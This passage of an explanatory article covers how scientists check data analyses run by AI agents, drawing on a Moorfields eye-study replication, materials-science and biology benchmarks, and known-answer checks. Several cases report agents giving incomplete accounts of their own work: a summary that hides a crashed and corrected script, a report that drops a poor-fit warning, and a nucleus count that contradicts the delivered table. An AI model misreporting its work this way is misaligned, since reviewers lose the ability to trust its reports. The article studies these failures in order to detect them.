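# How scientists review and verify data analyses performed by AI

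## What is checked when an AI system analyses scientific data

An AI-performed analysis is a data analysis in which an AI system, under human instruction, writes and runs the code and drafts the result. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code and reading files. A researcher might give an agent a folder of patient records and a question, and get back cleaned tables, a fitted statistical model, figures and several paragraphs of text. Someone has to decide whether to believe that text before anyone relies on it. Scientists have long made the same decision about the work of students and colleagues, and most of the checks they now apply to agents were in use before agents existed. The difference now is the volume of work. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist who directs Stanford's centre for reproducible science, remarks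 in Stanford University's *Symposium examines what AI means for reproducible science* (2026) that AI tools easily generate more output than people can review.

### The stages of an analysis

In a hypothetical trial, a sleep clinic gives a new drug to 100 insomnia patients over 65 and a placebo to another 100. For one night, each patient wears a wristband that records the hours slept. The clinic asks an AI agent to analyse the data to find out whether the drug lengthens sleep.

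People choose the question that the AI system works on. In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) separate problem framing (deciding what to compute, by which method and why) from coding, which turns those decisions into a program. They judge that AI tools code well but still need human guidance on framing. The researcher also has to tell the agent about the data. The system in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) gets this information from a document that also covers the laboratory setup, the physical constraints and the goals.

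The analysis plan is checked next. It sets out in writing, before the run, the data, variables, exclusions and methods. The clinic's plan is to compare mean hours slept, leave out patients with no recording, and adjust for age. Agents can also draft such plans. In the system that *VERITAS* (2026) describes, several agents discuss a hypothesis about measurements taken from images, and one then writes out the groups, the metrics, the statistical test and the covariates (the other variables for which the test adjusts). The agents are instructed not to replace the quantity in the question with a different one unless the hypothesis allows it, and to mark a hypothesis untestable when the data lack something it needs. Under that rule, an agent that found only "time in bed" in the clinic's files could not report it as sleep. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI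 for science*, leave approval of the plan to the researcher. Their platform for brain-imaging studies, Brain Researcher, can record a hash of the plan (a short code computed from the file) before the run, so that anyone can detect a later change.

During data preparation, the agent opens the files, works out what each column means, converts units, removes duplicates and joins tables. The agent in *SciDataCopilot* (2026) first writes a plan for this stage alone, stating which data to extract, how to clean each piece and how to combine them. A second agent criticises the plan and sends it back for revision until the second agent approves it or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

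*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes the computation as a loop in which the agent plans a step, writes the code, runs it, looks at the output, reflects, and plans the next step. This loop explains much about which errors survive. If a script crashes, the agent reads the error message and rewrites the line that failed, but if a script contains a bad analytical choice and still prints a well-formatted table, the agent sees no error message and goes on to the next step.

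The loop produces a result, here a difference in mean hours slept with its margin of error, and the agent drafts a written interpretation of it. A person can check the work at any of these points. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* divides the agent's work into stages partly so that each stage leaves an intermediate output for someone to inspect. The divisions also matter for the agent's performance. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents completed several individual stages but had lapses of attention over the whole pipeline.

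### Code that runs and is wrong

Suppose the clinic's wristband records a 0 when a patient leaves it off, as ten of the 100 patients in the drug group and two of the 100 in the placebo group did. Among the patients who wore it, mean sleep is 7.0 hours with the drug and 6.5 hours without it, a gain of half an hour. The agent's script includes the zeros when it averages each group, which lowers the mean to 6.30 hours for the drug group and 6.37 for the placebo group. The agent then drafts a paragraph saying that the drug makes no difference.

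The zeros are a defect, meaning an error that the owner of the analysis would send back for correction. They are also a silent error, meaning a defect that produces a plausible result and no error message. The analysis ran without crashing, and 6.3 hours is an ordinary night's sleep for an older adult.

Scientific software had silent errors long before agents wrote any of it. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, describes subtle faults that change a program's output without crashing it, and notes that software faults have forced scientists to retract published work. Agents produce the same kind of error. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged them without specifying which rows matched, so the software paired each row in one ranking with every row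 in the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five. Reading the agent's explanation may not reveal such errors. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can state in its rationale that it excluded trial accounts when the query it ran includes them.

The clinic's analysis has three more defects:

- The script leaves out the adjustment for age that the plan requires.
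- The plan drops patients with no recording, although five times as many of them took the drug. If the drug made people restless and they pulled the wristband off, dropping them flatters the drug.
- The draft makes its claim about "adults with insomnia", when every patient was over 65.

Two checks together find three of the four defects. A rule that hours slept must lie between 1 and 16 stops the run at the zeros. A colleague who compares the code and the draft with the plan notices the missing adjustment and the overbroad claim. The detection rate of a check is the share of the defects present that it finds, so the rule's detection rate is one in four and the colleague's is two in four. If the clinic then accepts the result, the unsuitable exclusion, which neither check found, becomes an escaped defect, meaning one still present when the result goes into use.

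These rates are easy to calculate because the example is invented and the total number of defects is known. In a real analysis nobody knows the total, so if a check finds nothing, the analysis may have no defects or the check may have missed them all. One way to test the check is to add errors on purpose, called seeded errors, and count how many it finds.

### Three questions for a reviewer

The four defects call for different kinds of scrutiny, because a reviewer can ask three separate questions about an analysis.

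The reviewer compares the code and the data with the plan to check whether the agent carried out the specified analysis. The zeros and the missing age adjustment are failures to do so, and finding them takes care and programming skill but little knowledge of sleep medicine. If nobody wrote down before the run how to treat patients without a recording, the reviewer has no plan to compare the script's treatment of them with.

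Reviewers check whether the analysis was the right one, because an agent can execute a poor plan perfectly. For example, whether to drop the patients with no recording depends on why they have none, and someone who knows the drug and the patients has to judge that. Kanewala and Bieman report that developers of scientific software draw a related distinction between "verification", which shows that the computational model works correctly, and "validation", which shows that the scientific model fits the phenomenon.

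Often there are several right ways to analyse the same data, and they give different results. Chen and colleagues describe a project in which seventy teams analysed one brain-imaging dataset. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. One response is multiverse analysis, which means running many defensible versions of an analysis and checking how much the result changes. In one of Chen and colleagues' own cases, a collaborator predicted that people with schizophrenia differ from controls more in the connections between brain systems than in those within them. After a human reviewer had corrected a scoring error, 12 of 24 versions supported the prediction. Every version that measured connectivity by Pearson or Spearman correlation supported it, and no version that used partial correlation or mutual information did. Checking the code for mistakes would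 not have shown which of these measures suits the question.

One check is whether the written claim follows from the output, since, as Chen and colleagues write, "executing an analysis is not the same as establishing a claim". The clinic's sentence about "adults with insomnia" would fail this check even if every number were right. Brain Researcher gives each claim one of six labels: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. It labelled the schizophrenia prediction as qualified and attached the conditions. Another analysis produced a map and an interpretation of where social-cognition activity lies in the brain across cultures, but the system blocked the claim because the subgroups held only six to eight entries each, against a recommended minimum of 17, and because a shift in the centre of a cluster cannot show that two clusters do not overlap.

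Scientists use several checks to answer these questions. In a known-answer check, they run the pipeline on a case whose correct result they already know, such as simulated patients with exactly half an hour of extra sleep built in (a positive control, where the pipeline should find an effect) or the real data with the drug labels shuffled (a negative control, where it should find none). Human-written tests compare the output of individual pieces of code with the output a person expects. A data contract is a set of machine-checked rules for the data at a given step, covering properties such as units, ranges, keys and row counts. The clinic's limit of 1 to 16 hours is one such rule. In independent reimplementation, a second programmer or agent rebuilds the analysis from the plan, and someone compares the two outputs. This is called double programming when two programmers work from one specification.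 Provenance records show which data, code, settings and actions produced the result, and an audit trail adds a time-stamped, tamper-evident record of who or what did each step. In expert reading, a person who knows the field reads the plan, code, output and text. A second AI system can review the same material before the expert starts.

Most of these bear on the first question. For the second and third, a good deal still rests on the expert.

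### Why a new result has no answer key

Software testers call whatever supplies the correct output an oracle. For an invoicing program, the tester knows what the total should be. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) explains that in ordinary testing the output either matches the correct one or does not. For scientific software, the correct output is typically unknown or known only roughly. In their review, Kanewala and Bieman count this "oracle problem" among the main obstacles. The problem follows from the purpose of research, since the clinic ran its trial to learn how much longer its patients would sleep.

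When the correct answer isn't known in advance, a defect can be mistaken for a discovery or for a problem with the theory. Kanewala and Bieman mention scientists who thought they had to modify their physics model or invent a new algorithm, but later found that the cause was small faults in the code. They also cite work in which several programs for geoscientists gave reasonable but essentially different results.

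Benchmarks, the standard task sets on which researchers score agents, come with answer keys. Using these, Yan and colleagues found that of 580 runs by one agent that scored zero, 405 had produced a wrong result that looked normal. A scientist with a new dataset cannot count such errors this way because there is no answer key.

Rerunning an AI agent is a weak check on its analysis, because runs that agree may all contain the same misreading. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents that repeatedly failed the same software-repair tasks and found that an agent's wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical from run to run.

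The remaining evidence is indirect. In metamorphic testing, testers check properties that must hold whatever the true answer is. For example, shuffling the order of the clinic's patients should leave the difference in means unchanged, and converting hours to minutes should multiply it by sixty. The faulty script passes both tests because zero hours is also zero minutes. The range rule catches the zeros but not the missing age adjustment. Confidence in a new result therefore comes from several partial checks that miss different defects, and how much confidence they justify depends on which defects each check could have found.

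Collecting new data is a stronger test than checking the analysis itself. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, points out that this test varies by field, from reproducible experiments in physics to clinical trials in medicine, and that it is slow and expensive. A clinic would therefore want to check its analysis of a first trial before paying for a second.

### Who answers for the result

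Publishers and funders largely agree on who is responsible for work that involves AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which issues recommendations for medical journals, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work, and humans are responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. Journals should require authors to disclose AI use, and nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Under the same ICMJE revision, all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and editors may ask which of them had access to the data and took part in the analysis.

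The publisher Springer Nature, in *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, calls human accountability "non-transferable". Researchers may use AI to select statistical methods and perform basic analyses, but they must validate the results and describe the use in the Methods section. The publisher also sorts uses by risk. Recommending a statistical test is amber, which calls for caution and human oversight. Generating an analysis and presenting it as human work is red, and forbidden. Data cleaning and deduplication are green, like polishing the language, and are still green in *Springer Nature journal policies*, a summary dated August 2026. The green class is meant for uses that do not influence scientific judgement. It is doubtful that data cleaning done by an agent belongs there, because in the sleep trial the handling of twelve zeros changed the result from a half-hour benefit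 to no effect.

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are non-binding recommendations for researchers, their institutions and funding bodies. They ask researchers to "remain ultimately responsible for scientific output", and they stress cross-validation in automated data analysis because it is hard to see how a model arrived at its response. Bridgeford and colleagues, quoted in The Transmitter, write that "AI wrote it" is not a valid defence for flawed methods or wrong results.

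Authors have begun to accept this responsibility in print. *Treatment-associated remodeling of a mitochondrial translation-related gene set*, a breast-cancer study, states that its authors used ChatGPT under supervision for code review and for help with the analysis and plotting code, and that they reviewed and verified all scripts and outputs used in the reported analyses. Such a statement identifies who is accountable, but not which checks the authors ran or what those checks could have found.

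Even before AI, scientists could be accountable for analyses they were unable to check. Steven Goodman, who works on research rigour at Stanford, describes in a Stanford University article (2026) how a senior scientist vouches for the integrity of a study and a problem then comes to light. In Goodman's view, the scientist was honestly attesting to "their faith in whoever handled the data". When an AI agent handled the data, the senior scientist still signs off on the study, but no colleague remembers the reasons for choices such as leaving zeros in the data.

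## Errors in AI-run analyses and where they become visible

A scientist approving an AI agent's analysis can check the final numbers, the row counts of the tables, the formula of the statistical model, the rest of the code, the log of what ran, and the written text. An error may be visible in only one of these. To learn where different errors show up, researchers need an analysis whose correct result they already know. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the data from a published Moorfields Eye Hospital study in London and compared its work with the original results and code.

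### The Moorfields experiment

The original study, *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (Fu et al., 2020), covers 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Patients received drug injections into the eye, and the clinic scored their vision by the number of letters they could read on a standard chart. Fu and colleagues analysed how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed at 70 or above, and how long it took to fall to 35 or below. They released their data and analysis script.

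Survival analysis estimates how long an event takes to happen, and it can include eyes that are lost to follow-up before the event. A Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of eyes that have had the event by each point in time, and its median is the time by which half have had it. A Cox model relates the rate of the event to characteristics such as age, and gives a hazard ratio for each. In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.434 per five letters, which means that among eyes that had not yet reached 70 letters, those that started five letters higher were reaching it at a 43% higher rate. Concordance measures how well the model ranks the eyes, as the share of comparable pairs in which the eye predicted to have the event first did. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and the reference model scored 0.749.

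Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, in three modes. Chat is a conversation, Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most autonomy and may choose its own programming language and strategy. They also varied how much they told the agent. At the lowest level, they gave it only the data, and it proposed research questions. At the middle level, it received the three outcomes, then wrote and carried out its own analysis plan. At the highest level, it received a plan that the investigators had drafted from the original paper. They ran each combination of mode and level three times, for a total of 27 runs. Nine runs produced only research questions, so the errors below come from the other 18, one of which produced no output.

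### What went wrong in the runs

**Eyes excluded at a cut-off.** For the question about reaching 70 letters, the reference script kept 5,978 eyes, but the agent kept 5,794 in seven of the nine runs where it wrote its own plan. Wu and colleagues traced the loss of 184 eyes in all six Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality, which excludes values exactly at the cut-off. If the sleep clinic's plan included patients aged 65 and over, but the script selected ages greater than 65, it would exclude everyone aged exactly 65. Because the same error occurred in all six runs, rerunning the agent would have seemed to confirm the smaller cohort.

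The loss of the 184 eyes was not visible in the final results. The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in the completed runs, with or without those eyes. Five of the affected runs gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which compounds over five letters to 1.44, almost exactly the reference value. A reviewer can detect the loss from the row count if they know what the count should be. The model could retrieve the published figure of 5,978 in separate sessions without the data files, but it did not compare its row count with that figure, and its summaries reported the script's count. In a new study with no published count, the reviewer can still list how many eyes each exclusion removes and look at those on the boundary.

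Close agreement between runs can also hide a discrepancy with the published median. The median time at 70 letters or above was 0.54 years in the runs, but Fu and colleagues report 1.1 years in their abstract. The runs and the paper may have used different definitions of the duration, but a reviewer who saw only the runs would have had no reason to question the figure.

In their plan, the investigators instructed the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model, and explained why. All eight runs that finished under this plan included it. In four of them, the hazard ratio for starting vision fell to between 1.219 and 1.264, 12 to 15% below the reference. In the other four, it stayed within 0.004 of the reference, so a reviewer could not have detected the error from the final number. One of those four is the run that Wu and colleagues call the most accurate. To find the error,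 a reviewer has to compare the model formula, often a single line of code, with the plan.

It is harder to say whether the plan was right to exclude the injections. Fu and colleagues' abstract lists the number of injections as a predictor, with a hazard ratio of 1.123. In a note to their results table, Wu and colleagues also treat the count as a required variable that the agent failed to model as changing over time, which seems to conflict with their text. Deciding whether the injections belong in the model takes a statistician who understands the treatment.

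One Cowork run, which used Python instead of R, divided the eyes' follow-up into too many intervals. Analysts divide follow-up this way, with one row per interval, to handle characteristics of an eye that change over time. The run produced 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference table, and concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Most readers would take this for a better model, and nothing in the model's output shows that 0.867 is wrong. The row count does reveal the error. A count of eyes might too, since the results table lists 5,809 for this run, although Wu and colleagues write that every completed run under the supplied plan had the correct cohort.

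The same run also got another result backwards. The agent wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision. The analysis measured the time until an eye lost good vision, so a hazard ratio above 1 meant an earlier loss, and the run's hazard ratio for starting vision was in the wrong direction. Checking the text against the numbers would not have revealed the error, because the two agreed. An ophthalmologist would expect eyes that start with better sight to keep it longer, and would go back to the code.

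In one Chat run, the summary reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning that the original script had crashed and been corrected. The plan treated vision as a continuous quantity, in steps of five letters, but the script entered it as a set of categories and crashed. Anyone who checked the numbers against the original script would have been reading code that had not produced them, but could have found which version ran in the log.

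An agent's numbers can match a reference perfectly when both contain the same error. Wu and colleagues tested a reference Cox model, which assumes that each hazard ratio stays constant throughout follow-up, and found that several key variables violated this assumption. The original code also ignored that rows from the same patient are related. None of the agent's original runs tested whether the hazard ratios were constant. When Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for diagnostics, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

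| Failure | What the final numbers looked like | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A strict inequality drops 184 eyes | Medians and hazard ratios close to the reference | Row count after each exclusion, then the filter in the code |
| The model includes a covariate that the plan excludes | Close to the reference in four runs, 12 to 15% low in four | Model formula, read against the plan |
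| The script cuts follow-up into too many intervals | Concordance of 0.867 instead of 0.749, which looks like an improvement | Row count of the interval table, then the code |
| The effect of starting vision points the wrong way | A hazard ratio on the wrong side of 1 | Domain knowledge, then the code |
| The summary omits a crash and a rerun | Numbers that match the rerun | Log, compared with the saved script |
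| The agent reports vision per letter instead of per five letters | 1.075 instead of 1.434 | The final number, once the reader checks its unit |
| The draft claims that one drug is superior, although the original study found no drug effect on this outcome | A claim of statistical significance | The statistical output, and domain knowledge |
| Nobody tests the model's assumptions | The same as in a reference with the same flaw | Code and log, which contain no such test |

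A reviewer who read only the final numbers would have been most likely to catch the unit error, which is the least harmful error in the table. Converting the unit takes one line of arithmetic. A count is enough to reveal the missing eyes and the extra intervals, but someone has to ask for it.

### Good plans with wrong code

All nine plans that the agent wrote named the right statistical methods, but their level of detail did not predict which runs would go well. Wu and colleagues single out two plans as the best. One was from the Chat run that crashed. The other, from a Cowork run, excluded the number of injections, but the agent's code included it, and the hazard ratio fell to 1.329 and the concordance to 0.668. The run with the least specific plan had exactly 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

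The nine plans show that a reviewer cannot infer the code from the plan, but they are too few to show that planning makes no difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models produce prose and code by separate processes. They add that limits on how much text a model can handle at once might also explain the gap between plan and code, but they tested neither explanation.

When the agent was given the investigators' plan, which specified the eligible eyes, it no longer made the missing-eyes error. But in every run it included a covariate that the plan just as clearly said to omit. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models reproduce what a text describes more reliably than they omit what it tells them to leave out. If this holds more widely, a reviewer with little time should first check that the analysis left out what the plan excluded.

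Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on instructions using *BIABench*, a set of 16 image-analysis tasks that they rebuilt from published biological studies. They gave one agent either a biologist's short request or a detailed protocol by an expert in image analysis, and tested it with two underlying language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the protocol raised the average score by 0.01 with one model and by less than that with the other. Scores on individual tasks changed much more, by an average of 0.21 and 0.11 for the two models, with some rising and others falling. With the weaker model, the protocol raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. The detailed protocol fixed some errors and introduced others, much as the investigators' plan did at Moorfields.

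This limits what a researcher gains by approving a plan before the run, as Chen and colleagues' Brain Researcher platform provides for.

### A taxonomy of errors and a way to test agents

Wu and colleagues sort the failures by the step at which they enter, and pair each with a likely mechanism and a remedy.

Some errors are already in the plan. One plan listed the number of injections as something that "may be used as a covariate", and the agent's code left it out. Wu and colleagues recommend writing instructions that leave the agent no choice. Other errors arise between the plan and the code, including the missing eyes, the excluded covariate and the extra intervals. To prevent or catch these, Wu and colleagues recommend stating whether each boundary value is included, naming the programming language, and checking the formula line by line. Errors can also arise between the code and the summary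 of results, as with the undisclosed rerun. The last group arises when the agent interprets the results for a clinical reader. Of the 17 written interpretations, Wu and colleagues rated eight satisfactory throughout, found minor problems in seven, and found clinically meaningful errors in two. One of the two contained the inverted effect, and in the other, the agent claimed that the drug aflibercept was superior.

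From this they build a minimum framework for evaluating any new agent or model release:

- Run the agent on real data that already have a validated analysis.
- Score each stage separately, so that a good plan cannot hide bad code.
- Repeat the test with little, some and full instruction.
- Inspect formulas, eligibility rules and the row structure of tables as well as the headline estimates.
- Compare the code directly with the plan.
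- Have a clinician judge whether the interpretation makes medical sense.
- Keep the list of known errors as a checklist, and record which ones disappear and which new ones turn up in each release.

Wu and colleagues advise hospitals to do this with their own unpublished data, because a model may have learned the answers to a public benchmark. The framework is for testing an agent before a scientist relies on it, but a reviewer can also use the error list to decide where to check a new result.

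The evidence for the taxonomy is limited in some respects. It comes from one version of one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned by hand. Each combination was run only three times, and the three Code runs with self-written plans were so alike that they provide little more evidence than a single run. The three modes differ in tools and interface as well as autonomy, so a difference in results between modes cannot be attributed to any one of these. Wu and colleagues checked the scripts for formulas, cohort rules and interval structure, but they reviewed code more closely by hand only when a run's numbers deviated from the reference. They could therefore have missed a defect elsewhere in the code that left those numbers unchanged.

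### Silent errors in other sciences

Materials scientists have found the same kind of failure in simulations of atoms. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026), human experts graded agents' errors as benign, loud or silent. The paper illustrates the grades with the time step, which is the amount of simulated time between calculations. If the researcher asks for 2 femtoseconds and the agent uses 1, the simulation wastes computing time but gives a valid answer, so the error is benign. At 10 femtoseconds the simulation crashes, which is a loud error. At 3 it finishes with corrupted thermodynamics, which is a silent error.

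Park and colleagues ran their system of cooperating agents 30 times on one problem, how fast lithium ions spread through a battery liquid. Twenty-two runs were free of errors, four had benign errors, and four had silent errors. A single agent with the same expert instructions did worse, with 17 sound runs, one loud error and 12 silent errors. Park and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the single agent for best performance.

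A comparison of four of these runs resembles the undisclosed rerun at Moorfields. The system had instructions to extend a simulation if a straight line fitted the ions' movement too poorly. In all four runs the fit fell just short, and the system reported the result anyway. Three of the reports mentioned the poor fit and recommended a longer simulation, so the experts graded them benign. They graded the fourth silent because it omitted the warning, although its numerical shortcoming was the same.

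In a separate test, a basic version of one agent wrote 100 scripts to measure how far lithium ions move, and 99 contained the same wrong option, which subtracted the average movement of the selected atoms instead of that of the whole system. Park and colleagues hold that a reviewer can catch silent errors only by inspecting the script. That seems right for a wrong option in a simulation command, but too strong for work with tables, where a row count can reveal an error before anyone opens the code.

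The company LatchBio tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 106 short analysis tasks it had built in epigenomics, the study of chemical marks and packaging that affect which genes are active. In *EpiBench*, Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026) reviewed failures on 25 of the tasks by hand and found wrong statistics, misapplied thresholds, wrong units and use of the wrong layer of data. In one case, the software's output had two rows for each methylation site, a place where DNA can carry a particular chemical mark, and agents counted the rows as two independent sites. This changed the statistics downstream, and a biologist could have spotted the error by asking how many sites the table should hold.

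In seven of the tasks that Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed, the agent computed the correct result but submitted something else. In four of these, the correct answer appeared in the agent's output before the agent replaced it with a more familiar default or a biological expectation. Reviewers can see this error in the log but not in the final answer.

A reviewer can sometimes spot an error without a reference answer because an agent's files contradict its own report. In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to count bright spots inside cell nuclei in 27 three-dimensional images. It reported measuring 1,609 nuclei, but the table it delivered held 266, because its final check had counted a different intermediate result from the one it saved. A reviewer could have found this mismatch by counting the table's rows. The correct analysis has 2,062 nuclei. The agent's spot counts also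 ranked the experimental conditions in the wrong order, which reversed the biological conclusion. The agent had made 27 quality-control images that would have shown neighbouring nuclei merged into one, but it never looked at them.

Another agent's output on the same task contained no such contradiction. The agent used a standard method, delivered complete tables and ranked the conditions correctly, but it found 1.2 spots per nucleus in normal cells, compared with 36 in the reference. Its detector accepted isolated spots and discarded the dense clusters that contained most of the spots. Pan and colleagues traced this error to thresholds that the agent had set once and never checked against the images. That check would have required someone who knew what these cells look like.

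Reviewers can catch many failed AI analyses by counting the results. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents on large biological datasets, the most common failure was submitting far too many or far too few results. This made up between 25 and 71% of the failures that the evaluators classified, depending on the agent. The share may shrink as models improve. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) records the first error in each failed analysis and finds that stronger models misread the task or pick the wrong variables less often, but still use wrong methods and misdescribe relationships between variables. Counting the results would not reveal either of these remaining errors.

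## Checks against known answers

Wu and colleagues could count the missing eyes at Moorfields because they had a validated analysis to compare with. A scientist with new data may have no such analysis, but can test the pipeline on another case whose answer is known. Something in the pipeline needs fixing if it gets that case wrong, but getting it right rules out only the defects that would have changed that answer.

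### What goes in and what should come out

The most familiar check is to give an agent the data behind a published measurement and see whether it reproduces the published value within the stated uncertainty. Agents often fail. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which asks them to replicate whole astrophysics papers. Success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check misses errors that don't change the main result, such as the 184 missing eyes, and errors that the original researchers also made.

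For a positive control, the sleep clinic could run its script on an older trial of a pill known to work, and the script should report longer sleep. If the clinic knows that the pill lengthens sleep but not by how much, a script that doubles every effect will pass. A script that can't detect small effects will also pass if the old pill had a large one.

For a negative control, the clinic can shuffle the drug and placebo labels. The script should then find a difference significant at the 5% level only by chance, in about ten of 200 shuffles. The clinic's faulty script, which averages in the zeros, passes this test. The zeros bias the result only because the drug group has more of them, and shuffling spreads them across both groups.

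A better negative control keeps the real labels and changes the outcome to something the drug cannot affect. Suppose the wristband also logs room temperature, and logs 0 when nobody is wearing it. If every bedroom were at 20 degrees, the faulty script would report an average of 18.0 degrees for the drug group and 19.6 for the placebo group. A sleeping pill cannot change the temperature of a bedroom, so the clinic would know to look for a fault in the data or the code.

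Researchers can also inject a signal into real data. The clinic could pick half of the placebo patients at random, add half an hour to each night of their recorded sleep, and check whether the pipeline finds the added half hour. This keeps the irregularities of real records, which a simulation may lack. This test cannot reveal errors that depend on something the injection leaves out, such as patients pulling off the wristband if the drug makes them restless.

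With fully simulated data, the researcher chooses every true value and can generate as many datasets as needed. But the simulation contains only the complications someone thought to include.

Checks based on limiting cases and conservation laws need no reference result, because the answer follows from logic or physics. If every patient slept exactly seven hours, the drug effect must be zero. The patients analysed and the patients excluded must add up to 200. In a simulation of atoms that exchange no energy with their surroundings, the total energy should stay constant, and a drift may mean that the time step is too long. These checks miss errors that don't break the rule, such as swapped drug and placebo labels, which reverse the clinic's conclusion but leave the patient total at 200.

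### Counting how often the interval covers the truth

Suppose the clinic simulates 200 trials. In each, 100 patients on the drug sleep 7.0 hours on average and 100 on placebo sleep 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours between patients. The true effect is always 0.5 hours. The pipeline analyses each trial and reports a 95% interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The clinic counts how many of the 200 intervals contain 0.5.

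The expected count is 190, but a correct pipeline will rarely produce exactly that number. Each interval covers the true value with probability 0.95, so the count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 3.1. Allowing 1.96 standard deviations either way gives 184 to 196 intervals, or roughly 92% to 98%. A count of 186 is within this range, but a count of 170 is low enough to be cause for concern.

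Two hundred trials are too few to reliably detect a small fault. If 95% intervals actually cover the truth only 90% of the time, the count will still fall within the acceptable range about one time in five. With 2,000 trials, that range narrows to about 94% to 96%.

When the simulated wristbands record zeros for ten patients on the drug and two on placebo, the faulty script's estimates centre on −0.07 hours instead of 0.5. The zeros also inflate the spread, which makes the intervals wide, and just under half of them contain the true value. That is far below 92%, so the check reveals the defect. But if every simulated patient has a full night's recording, about 95% of the same script's intervals contain the true value, and the script passes.

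The check therefore depends on somebody knowing that patients take their wristbands off. If an agent writes both the analysis and the simulation, it may well leave the zeros out of the simulation for the same reason it mishandled them in the analysis.

The script's missing age adjustment would go undetected either way. If the clinic assigned the drug at random, ignoring age leaves the estimate right on average but makes the intervals wider than necessary. To notice that, the clinic has to compare the intervals' width with what a good analysis would achieve, as well as count how many contain the true value.

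Fixing the true effect at half an hour also tests the pipeline at only one value. Simulation-based calibration is the general form of the check, and statisticians use it for Bayesian analyses. These begin with a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, called the prior, and update it with the data to give another, called the posterior. The procedure is:

1. Draw a true effect at random from the prior.
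2. Simulate a dataset with that effect.
3. Run the pipeline and take, say, 99 random draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the true effect. This count, the rank, is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the computation is correct, all 100 possible ranks are equally likely because, given the data, the true effect and the 99 draws come from the same distribution. If the ranks pile up at both ends, the posterior is too narrow and the pipeline is overconfident. If they pile up in the middle, the posterior is too wide, and if they pile up at one end, the estimates are biased.

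A pipeline that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass this check, because the true effects were also drawn from the prior. A pass also shows only that the computation agrees with the assumed model, not that real patients behave like the model.

### The gravitational wave in the envelope

Physicists used known answers in this way long before they had agents, and once tested a whole scientific organisation. LIGO and Virgo are detectors in the United States and Italy that look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time from events such as colliding black holes. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. The teams routinely added simulated signals to test their searches. *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, by the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, describes a blind test they also agreed to. A few chosen members could secretly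 add signals to the data during the observing run, or add none, and would put a record of what they had done in an envelope. The analysts would open it only after finishing their searches.

On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, and scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute. They recognised the rising "chirp" of two dense objects spiralling together. They knew the signal might have been planted but proceeded as if it were real. They alerted telescopes, which photographed the part of the sky it seemed to come from, around the constellation Canis Major, and the event became known as the Big Dog. Over the following months, teams searched for an instrumental cause and found none. They first estimated the chance that noise had produced the event at "much less than 1%", and after careful analysis they concluded that noise would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years.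 Other teams estimated the objects' masses, spins and position. *Big Dig*, an account by a co-chair of the review of those estimates, describes this as the first test of the estimation codes in realistic conditions.

The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting in Arcadia, California, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

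The search had found the planted signal at the right time and matched its shape well, but the analysts had identified its source as two black holes near Canis Major. The signal was meant to represent a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Within hours, the analysts found that the mistakes were in the injection. The team that planted the signal had used old software with an outdated model of the waveform and a wrong sign in the signal sent to one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both, their methods recovered the right values.

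So a mismatch with a known answer doesn't show whether the analysis or the answer is wrong. The exercise was also limited, because finding one strong signal is little evidence of how many weak ones the search would miss. But it tested parts of the process that a simulation on one researcher's computer cannot, including the alerts, the committee and the decision to publish. Planting errors to test reviewers, discussed later with automation bias, works on the same principle.

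### What the controls caught in agents' analyses

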